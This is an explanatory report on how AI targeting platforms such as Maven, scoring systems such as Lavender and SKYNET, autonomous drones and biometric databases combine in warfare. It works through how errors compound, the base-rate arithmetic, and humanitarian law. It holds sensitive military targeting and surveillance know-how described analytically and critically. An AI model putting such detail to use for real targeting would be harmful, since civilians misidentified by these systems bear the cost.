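# Combined AI, Surveillance and Robotic Systems in Warfare: How Errors Compound and How They Are Reviewed

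## What is being combined, and how do the parts connect?

In military affairs, convergence is the linking of surveillance, predictive software, artificial intelligence (AI), robotic weapons and biotechnology so that one system's output is another's input. Most of the parts are old. Armies photographed enemy ground from aircraft in the First World War, and computers have helped commanders choose between plans since the 1970s. For most of that time, people carried information from one machine to the next, sometimes as paper printouts. Software now transfers much of it, which speeds up the work. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was about ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think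 tank.

### The five components

Surveillance supplies the raw data, such as drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted calls. A typical military use is watching one place for days. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone looking at the footage. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

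Predictive analytics software uses records of known people or places to estimate something nobody has observed directly, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group. The best-known military example is Lavender, an Israeli system. According to press accounts, which the Israeli army disputes, it scored residents of Gaza for likely links to Hamas.

Most of what is now called AI uses machine learning. Software learns to recognize a tank by adjusting its internal numbers over many labeled examples until its answers match the labels, rather than by following rules that someone wrote down. Militaries use machine learning mainly for computer vision, which finds and labels vehicles, buildings and people in images. Large language models, the kind of machine learning behind chatbots, work on text.

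Robotics covers machines that move and act in the world. The most obvious military example is the attack drone, which in Ukraine can now steer itself for the last seconds of its flight.

Biotechnology fits least well with the other components. Its closest battlefield use is biometrics, the measurement of bodies to identify people, which only loosely counts as biotechnology. Clearview AI, an American company, offered Ukraine a facial-recognition system that the company says is built on 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that the system's reliability is unclear and that the legality of scraping the images from the internet is uncertain. The system connects to the other components by matching a face on camera to a name, which can then be used to find any files held under that name.

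These categories overlap. Machine learning usually produces both a person's score and a drone's ability to follow a truck. Wood and colleagues argue against treating military "AI" as one thing, because an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. That is good advice for judging a single product, but it helps less when products use each other's output, since a fault in a camera's labeling software can then become a fault in a target list.

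### Maven, from drone video to targeting platform

The fullest public example of such linking is Project Maven, which the US defense department launched in 2017 to have software detect, tag and track objects in its surveillance footage. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in a demonstration that the motive was that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Google, an early partner, announced its withdrawal in June 2018 after thousands of employees signed a petition, as The Cipher Brief's *Who Should Give the Kill Command?* (2019) recounted. Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in soon afterward and has been the main contractor since.

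Strictly, Maven is the Pentagon program, which also develops target-recognition models, and Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built platform that combines the models' output with other data. In everyday use, "Maven" means the platform. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the platform in May 2024, worth up to $480 million, and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, assuming that the 20,000 reported in May 2025 grew at the rate Palantir claims. Stanley said, in remarks reported in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, that by September 2026 the department was also finding uses for Maven in logistics, troop readiness and budgeting.

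At Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the number at more than 150. Industry sources told CSIS that the total has grown significantly since 2024.

A language model came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring its model, Claude, onto classified networks. According to CSIS, a language model in Maven lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, looks for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and helps develop courses of action. Military Times reported that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. CSIS, which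 used unpublished Palantir documents as well as press reports, does not describe these uses, so the only evidence for them is journalism.

Accounts differ on which AI models Maven has used and when. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that several people told the BBC in October that the department had been using Claude only a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, and that the model was embedded in Maven. The article also includes the department's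 statement that it had now stopped using Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, names models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements in an interview summarized in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. An outsider could not determine from these statements which company's model was used in a strike from the summer of 2026.

### One target, from sensor to damage assessment

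The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. To see where software is used in these steps, suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher parks behind a warehouse at the edge of a town.

A drone films a truck, and a computer-vision model searches the video and draws a yellow box around the vehicle on an analyst's screen. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. Computer vision has improved a good deal since then.

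The detection then goes onto a shared map, where the platform fuses it with radar, intercepted signals and documents. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent thinking about it. Fusion reduces the time spent collecting, but it also combines new video with database entries for sites that analysts classified years earlier. A school in the Iranian town of Minab, on land that had been part of a naval compound, reached the American target list through such an entry.

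The system then gives the object two scores that are easy to confuse. One is the model's confidence that the object is a launcher, and the other is a priority, which ranks how much destroying it would help the campaign. A high priority is not evidence that the object is a launcher, and even the confidence score can be misleading. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to the general who described it.

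Target nomination means proposing a person, object or place for attack, and it takes a few clicks. "Left click, right click, left click," Stanley said as he turned an object on the map into a detection and moved it into the targeting workflow. Staff once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review of the Minab strike told the Los Angeles Times that, before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes.

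Target vetting checks that the intelligence behind a nominated target is accurate and current, for example that a launcher is still behind a warehouse and that the building is still used as a warehouse. Analysts and imagery specialists have traditionally done this work, and Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Since Minab, the company has nonetheless added functions that recheck the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says these functions have already caught some anomalies.

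A commander decides whether to approve the target, normally with a lawyer's advice. By then, the platform has listed the aircraft and missiles within reach, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike order can go out from the same screen. Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, that once a person approves the target, Palantir's software can send the data straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile.

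Damage assessment is the last step in the chain. The user watches the effects through the same kinds of surveillance feed used to find the truck. Overhead video shows well enough whether the launcher burned, but it is much poorer evidence of who was in the warehouse.

The claimed savings in staff and time are large. In the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment CSIS quotes. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Taken at face value, that is about 14 seconds of planning per strike, but the figure comes from a contractor and presumably leaves out the lawyers and commanders. CSIS holds that the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigor, but its figures measure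 staff and speed, and give little indication of how often analysts identified targets correctly.

### Who selects the target

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information and recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference is whether a person or the machine selects the target, and it has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A simple mine-like device can be autonomous, and a platform running the best language model is decision support as long as a person must approve its recommendations.

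The word "formally" matters in that definition because, in the arrangement Rozouvan describes, the human share of the process may shrink to a tap on a phone. Polly Scully, Palantir's defense lead in Britain, says customers can automate targeting as far as they want within legal bounds. But a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. Both remarks can be true, since customers can use the same product with careful human judgment or with hardly any.

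American policy does not specify how much human judgment is required. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" for each use of force, though many people believe it does, according to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose office rewrote the directive in 2023. Senior leaders must carry out two additional reviews for some kinds of autonomous weapon.

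### The robotic end

Russian jamming is the main reason for the push toward autonomy in Ukraine. Operators who fly drones by video link often lose the signal just before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* details the remedy, known as target lock, which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th "RAID" regiment, explained to Business Insider. The operator finds the target on the screen and marks it for the guidance software, which tracks it in the camera image and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the satellite navigation, the video or the command link, the drone continues to the object the operator marked. A steep dive can also break the connection between the Hornet strike drone and its operator, which runs through a Starlink satellite terminal.

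With target lock, a person still selects the target, so the function alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. Other functions come closer to autonomous targeting. In June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to sites near Russian air bases and by its own count hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along the planned route, with warheads that armed themselves on detecting a target. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports this but also states that Ukraine does not fight with fully automated weapons. In these cases, the software determined the moment of attack and perhaps the individual plane, after people had chosen the bases and the kind of aircraft.

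A specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a further step, in which the operator guides a drone to an area and the drone then searches for and identifies a target on its own. Such a drone would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The specialist warns that on a 200-kilometer flight, a system error could turn it against friendly troops or civilians.

Ukrainian manufacturers are cautious about autonomous targeting for practical reasons as much as moral ones. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final strike to an operator, as do all the other Ukrainian drone companies the reporters spoke to. Matviyuk still wants to keep reducing the operator's role, and thinks autonomous targeting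 already works for large offensives against targets in the open.

The United States wants far more of these machines. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces at scale while "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal year 2027 for the group it intended to turn into such a command. That was up from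 $225 million and was more than it requested for the entire Marine Corps.

In early December 2026 the command was still a plan. The president can create it and notify Congress afterward, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for this in Congress looked doubtful. The command's name also reflects a looser meaning of autonomy than the one used in the legal debate, since many unmanned weapons have a person steering them. The Army's parallel plans give more detail on how the parts may connect. The systems it wants to field by fiscal 2028 include robots for reconnaissance and target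 acquisition at one end of the kill chain and robotic artillery, rockets and missiles at the other (Military Times, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026), with platforms like Maven in between.

### Three legal rules and five words

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, protects civilians and limits how war is fought. It binds the people who attack, whatever tools they use. Three of its principles matter most for targeting. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out most fully. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the three principles as customary law.

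Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The launcher is a military objective, but the warehouse is one only if its use or location makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt about a person, or about a place such as a house or a school, must presume civilian status.

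Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attackers expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Compliance depends on what they could reasonably expect beforehand, so a count of the dead afterward is evidence about that expectation but cannot by itself show whether the attack broke the rule.

Under the rules on precautions in attack, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. UN investigators found that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target at Minab. Software can both increase and reduce the amount of checking that is feasible. A platform that can bring up every recent image of a site in seconds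 allows more checking, while a plan for 1,000 strikes in a day leaves less time for it.

An error is a wrong belief or a malfunction, while a violation is a breach of law. Striking a crane mistaken for a launcher is an error, but it may still have been lawful if the attackers took every feasible step to check. The same strike is also a violation if they had a recent photograph at hand and did not look at it. A violation can also occur without any error, as when a commander knows exactly who is in a warehouse and accepts a plainly excessive number of deaths.

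Misuse is use outside lawful or approved purposes. If a phone-tracking tool is approved for finding bomb makers, an officer who uses it to follow a journalist is misusing it, even if the tool works perfectly. Some misuse breaks only a department's rules or a supplier's contract, not the law.

Review means finding out what happened, while accountability means that someone answers for it, whether through a trial, a dismissal, compensation or a public admission. Either can happen without the other. Investigators may trace a strike to one outdated database entry, yet no one is held accountable. A commander may also take the blame and resign before anyone has found the entry, which is then still in the database when the next target list is drawn up.

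## Why does predicting who is an enemy flag so many of the wrong people?

An analyst can check a database entry for a building against last week's satellite image, but no image shows whether a man belongs to an armed group, especially one whose members wear no uniform and sleep at home. Armies therefore use pattern-of-life analysis, inferring who someone is, or what people use a place for, from observed movements and contacts. Software now does this for whole populations. Bad data explains some of its mistakes, but even a good model with decent data flags many civilians, because civilians vastly outnumber fighters among the people it searches.

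### From phone records to a ranked list

Intelligence officers first list people they believe are members of the enemy group. Membership becomes the training label, the answer the model should learn to give. Developers then train the model on whatever surveillance data they have about those people, such as calls, contacts, movements and photos, and it learns which details distinguish them from everyone else.

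A 2021 book on building a "target machine" gives examples of such details. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) identifies the book's author as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises a person's score, and so does changing phones every few months or moving often. These are measurable proxies that tend to go along with membership but don't prove it. A courier may change phones to avoid being followed, but a family may also change phones because the old ones are under the rubble of its apartment.

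The model then gives each person in the population a score and ranks people by it. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person counts as a suspect. A high threshold produces a short list with few mistakes but misses many fighters. Lowering it catches more fighters but also flags many more civilians. Where to set it depends on how many mistakes an army will accept, which cannot be worked out from the data. The head of Unit 8200's AI center said in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

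Developers often have a list of confirmed members of an armed group but rarely have one of confirmed civilians. The Israeli system Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning, according to the computer scientist Rainer Rehak in *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. In this method, the model is given some confirmed members and many people whose status is unknown, and it picks out the unknown people who resemble the members. Checking the result is hard because nobody knows which of the people it picked out are civilians. After the fighting of May 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found a related gap in an Israeli system for finding buildings. Analysts had discarded the intelligence on things they had examined and cleared, so the system had plenty of examples of targets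 and few of non-targets.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

A false positive is a person or object wrongly identified as a target. The base rate is the share of the searched population that belongs to the category sought. The number of false positives among the people flagged depends on the base rate at least as much as on the quality of the model.

Suppose an army searches 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters, so the base rate is 1 percent. Its model catches 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,000 fighters and 49,500 of the other 990,000 people, so only about 15 percent of the people it flags are fighters. A much better model, which catches the same number of fighters but wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of everyone else, raises that share to about 65 percent.

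| | 5% of others wrongly flagged | 0.5% of others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Others flagged | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Total flagged | 58,500 | 13,950 |
| Share of flagged who are fighters | 15% | 65% |

The first model classifies 95 percent of the million people correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 99 percent of them, because only 10,000 are fighters. For nine in ten people on the list to be fighters, the model could wrongly flag only 1,000 of the 990,000 non-fighters, or about 0.1 percent.

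The first model's list is far more accurate where fighters are common. Among 1,000 men filmed at a training camp, half of them fighters, it would flag 450 fighters and 25 others, so about 95 percent of its list would be right. An error rate therefore means little unless the developers also say whom they searched.

A list on which 15 percent of the people are fighters is still a great help to an analyst deciding whom to investigate. An analyst who opens only flagged files finds a fighter in about one of every six or seven, compared with one in a hundred when opening files at random. But if the army bombed everyone on the list, most of the people it aimed at would be civilians.

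### SKYNET and the journalist

The clearest published error rates come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency was looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders, and it searched the metadata of about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan. Phone metadata records where a phone has been and which numbers it has contacted. The agency's model used 80 measurements of each phone's behavior.

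The analysts had seven phones known to belong to couriers. They trained the model on six and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. When they set the model to catch half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. After they added more training examples, the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

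Both rates are very low, but they flag thousands of phones when applied to 55 million. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that 0.18 percent is about 99,000 phones. At 0.008 percent, the number is 4,400. The slides give no estimate of the number of couriers. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 of them, the improved model would flag 500 along with 4,400 other people, and about one flagged phone in ten would be a courier's.

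Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. The longer quotation in ZME Science shows that his criticism applies only if the agency tested the model on the same records it had used for training. The analysts say they left each courier out of training when testing the model on that courier, so this objection probably fails. But seven couriers are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, since finding or missing one changes it by 14 percentage points. The analysts also added phones that had "interesting" travel patterns and appeared in an intelligence report that used the word "courier". These examples were even weaker, because the analysts had partly chosen them for the behavior that the model was supposed to discover.

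The highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, who ran Al Jazeera's bureau in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an Al Jazeera employee. Softpedia's *NSA experiment tracks over 55 million phones* treats this as a false positive, citing the network of contacts Zaidan had built for interviews. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda goes to the same places as its couriers and calls some of the same people, and metadata does not record the reason for the travel or the calls.

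The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, which the analysts took as a sign that they were "on the right track". They had some reason to, because a random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. But the agency monitors people it suspects, so the match shows only that the model flagged some of the same people. It gave no evidence about the other 479. The slides are about which phones to watch and do not mention strikes, so Privacy International's headline about thousands of deaths goes well beyond them.

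### Lavender

Lavender's scores reportedly led to bombings. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call based their account on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. By that account, the system rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people, most of them as junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

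About two weeks into the war in Gaza, officers checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked and found that it was right about 90 percent of them. The army then approved its general use. After that, the sources said, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. Viveros Álvarez (2024) warned in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that biased training data may lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants, an error that checking a target's sex would not have corrected.

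The officers drew their sample from people Lavender had already marked, so the 10 percent figure means that about one in ten of those people, or 3,700 out of 37,000, was misidentified. It does not mean that Lavender was wrong about one in ten of all the residents it scored, which would be 230,000 people, six times as many as were on the list. The 3,700 are about 0.16 percent of everyone in Gaza who was not a militant, which is close to SKYNET's first false alarm rate. Yet Lavender's list would be mostly right and SKYNET's almost entirely wrong, because militants made up more than one in a hundred of Gaza's residents, while couriers were a tiny fraction of Pakistan's phone users.

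The true share may have been higher than 10 percent. According to +972 Magazine, the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A police officer or rescue worker on its payroll is affiliated with Hamas but is generally still a civilian under the law of war. The list also seems too long. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on it were correctly identified, that would be 33,300 people, but American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000, according to The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024). Islamic Jihad's members may account for the difference, but a loose definition of affiliation could also explain it.

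The threshold also changed. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure from above to find more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the officer said, the system began to flag civil defense workers and police. People with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so checking a sample at one threshold does not show how accurate the list is at a lower one. Viveros Álvarez makes a similar point about any advertised success rate for a system that keeps learning from new data.

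The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

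Part of this is compatible with the officers' testimony, since an army can require a proper examination on paper while an officer on shift spends only 20 seconds on it. The denial that the system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which the head of the AI center described a system that learns from known militants and rates other people by their likeness to them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defense think tank, holds that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. The military has not done so. The 10 percent figure is an internal result that reached the public through anonymous sources, and nobody outside the military had audited it by October 2026, when *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reviewed the evidence.

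### Gospel and Where's Daddy

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, does for buildings roughly what Lavender reportedly does for people. It combines intelligence and points analysts to places that armed groups may be using. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* points out that Kochavi was comparing how fast the army proposed targets, not how many it struck. The military says that analysts must investigate each suggestion and get an authorized officer's approval. But an army that goes from one target a week to a hundred a day must either do several hundred times as much checking or check each target less.

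Where's Daddy? is a tracking tool and does not predict who is a militant. According to +972 Magazine, officers entered the names of people Lavender had marked, and the software alerted them when one of these people reached the family home. It follows a phone or other signal, so it can track the wrong person when the phone changes hands. The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes also happened when a target gave his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Junior staff could add names. One source added about 1,200 in a day on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

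Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, though it cautioned that it could not see exactly which data Lavender used. Its concern about proxies fits what happened in Gaza, where the war made most people move house, lose phones and borrow new ones. If the system still treated such changes as suspicious in 2024, as it might have in 2022, fleeing the bombing would have raised people's scores.

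### What armies share with courts and police

Courts and police forces were scoring people long before Lavender became public. American judges use risk scores to decide who gets bail, and police in Chicago ranked residents by their chance of being involved in a shooting. Deeks (2018), in *Predicting Enemies*, argued that armies would borrow such tools to decide whom to detain, where to patrol and whom to target, and that the tools' faults would carry over. One example is Beware, a program that labels people red, yellow or green for police. It may label a pastor red because he befriends young men with arrest records, which is the same mistake as SKYNET's high score for a reporter.

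The argument remains unproven as a forecast of where military software would come from. Deeks had found no evidence that the US military was studying police algorithms, and SKYNET is six years older than the article. The military and the police have shared a supplier, though. Palantir builds Maven Smart System and also made a tool for the New Orleans police that singled out people likely to be involved in violence. The argument about faults is much stronger, and an army is mostly in a worse position than a court.

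Predicting who is an enemy flags many of the wrong people partly because the training labels are scarce and unreliable. Researchers trained one bail algorithm on more than 500,000 defendants in New York City and tested it on 200,000 others, and they knew whether police had arrested each released defendant again. Arrests are a biased measure, because police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, but they give researchers a result to check predictions against. The NSA had only seven couriers as labeled examples. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. A wrong label does more damage than a single wrong name on a target list, because it affects how the model scores other people. If a rescue worker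 is labeled a militant in the training data, the model learns to treat that worker's calling patterns as suspicious and raises the score of everyone who shares them.

Soldiers also have little reason to keep good records under fire. Deeks recounts that when an American team in Iraq tried to use data to stop roadside bombs, the troops who were supposed to collect it were more concerned with surviving. Bombs that failed to explode left more evidence than those that worked, so the government knew most about the least effective bombs.

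What counts as suspicious also varies by place and over time. Carrying a gun is poor evidence that a man is a fighter in Yemen or Afghanistan, where many men carry one. Deeks warned against assuming that behavior in one conflict carries over to the next, and it may not even carry over from one month to the next. Fighters who learn how their enemy finds them leave their phones behind, while fleeing civilians start to look like fighters. Suppose that in the earlier example the share of fighters flagged falls from 90 to 50 percent and the share of others wrongly flagged doubles to 10 percent. The model then flags 5,000 fighters and 99,000 other people, so fewer than 5 percent of the people it flags are fighters.

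Regular testing would reveal such a decline, and Deeks recommended it, but testing requires accurate records of who the targets turned out to be. In late 2026, +972 Magazine published a further investigation, summarized by the Turkish state broadcaster in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (TRT Haber). The investigation found that the Israeli army recorded everyone it had killed after the algorithm flagged them as a "terrorist", which made it impossible to check the system's errors. TRT Haber's language is hostile to Israel, so its wording needs some caution. If an army kills 1,000 flagged people, 100 of them civilians, and records all 1,000 as militants, its records will show no errors. If developers then train the next version on those records, they train it to classify people like those 100 civilians as militants.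 Whether the Israeli military retrained Lavender in this way is not publicly known.

### What would people have done instead?

Defenders of scoring compare it with human judgment, which also has a poor record. Deeks, who is no enthusiast for scoring, cites research in which a bail algorithm would have led to about 20 percent less crime by jailing different people, without jailing more of them. The senior officer who described Lavender's flaws to +972 Magazine also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer defended accepting Lavender's margin of error for junior militants because there is no time in war to build a case against each one.

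The writer Amy Neustein made a fuller version of this argument for Israel National News in 2026, according to a summary by Lebanon24. Hamas was holding more than 240 hostages, Israel's allies wanted a shorter war, and analysts had to match call records, surveillance footage and facial-recognition data by hand. Neustein argues that if Israel had insisted on purely human vetting, it might have fallen back on older, less accurate ways of fighting. She also thinks American police work shows that people bring their own biases.

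These arguments are persuasive for using scores to narrow a search. A person who has to find 10,000 fighters among a million adults will do better with a ranked list than without one, and may treat people more evenly. The arguments are weaker as a defense of striking people because they are on the list. To assess that defense, we would want the error rate of human analysts working through the same files, which neither the Israeli military nor its defenders have published. RUSI's commentary accepts that AI could make targeting more precise, but concludes that in Gaza the tools were used more for speed than for accuracy.

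The comparison also assumes that the army would have gone after the same people anyway. +972 Magazine's sources said that before October 2023 the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, a few dozen people whom intelligence staff could check one by one. It did not routinely track junior members. The army had therefore not been trying to bomb the homes of most of the 37,000, so in their cases there was no earlier, more careful human decision to compare with.

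## What does biotechnology add?

The target lists drawn up for Pakistan and Gaza depended largely on phones, which people lend and lose. A fingerprint stays with its owner, so biometrics ought to prevent some of the mistakes made when a phone changes hands, but they can make other mistakes last longer. Most other military biotechnology concerns an army's own soldiers, and little of it has a documented connection with AI targeting.

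| Use | Readiness in late 2026 | Connection with targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, iris, face and DNA matching | Fielded | Documented for watch lists, arrests and tracing bomb makers, but not for AI strike lists |
| Gait matching | In police use in China, in trials elsewhere | Research aims at use from drones |
| Wearable sensors | Partly fielded, partly in trials | Location leaks have exposed soldiers; no documented link with AI targeting |
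| Stimulant drugs | Fielded | They affect the people who attack; no documented link with AI |
| Brain-reading headsets | In trials | Documented in one test of target spotting; combat use is a forecast |
| Implants or genetic changes in healthy soldiers | Speculative | Forecast only |

AI might also help people make biological weapons, which is a serious danger but a separate one from mistakes in identifying targets.

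### Matching a body to a file

A biometric system measures part of a body, turns the measurement into a string of numbers and compares it with stored ones. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Confirming that a person is who he says he is takes one comparison, but identifying an unknown person means comparing him with every record, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 1,000 records will almost never produce a false match, but a search of 2.5 million will produce two or three on average. The error rate is far lower than that with ten good fingerprints and may be much higher with one blurred photo of a face.

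Armies use the methods in different places. An iris scan usually requires the person to stand close to a camera and keep still. Fingerprints and DNA stay behind on objects, so a laboratory can connect a bomb to someone who was miles away when it went off. A camera can capture a face without the person knowing. Gait, the way someone walks, can identify a person whose face is covered. The Chinese company Watrix told the Associated Press in 2018 that its gait software worked from 50 meters away, and police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has since funded work on recognizing people from drones by combining face, gait and body shape. If this work succeeds, biometrics would enter at the start of the kill chain, but there is no public evidence that an army selects targets this way.

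### The Afghan databases

The Pentagon created its central biometric database, ABIS, in 2004. It was meant for people in Iraq and Afghanistan who might be a security risk, but it also included Afghans who applied for work on American bases. By late 2011 the military had collected data on 2 million Afghans, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Taipei Times (2011). In a guide for commanders, the military recommended enrolling everyone who lived in an operational area.

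Colonel Fred Washington, who directed the Army's biometrics task force, said biometrics had identified 3,000 suspects on the two most serious watch lists since 2007, and that prints on bomb remains had often led to the bomb maker. An official quoted by Central Command said the technology allowed forces to "precisely target terrorists and insurgents". This is the best-documented link between biometrics and targeting, and it relied mainly on laboratories and watch lists. The 3,000 suspects were about one for every 670 people enrolled, and Washington did not say how many of the identifications were correct.

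A Times reporter, Rod Nordland, let soldiers test the equipment on him. The laptop matched his fingerprints and irises to Haji Daro Shar Mohammed, a heavily bearded Afghan on a terrorist watch list, with the note "Deny access, do not hire, subject poses a threat." Nordland, an American of Norwegian descent, was unlikely to be mistaken for him, but a bearded Afghan laborer would have had more trouble explaining the match.

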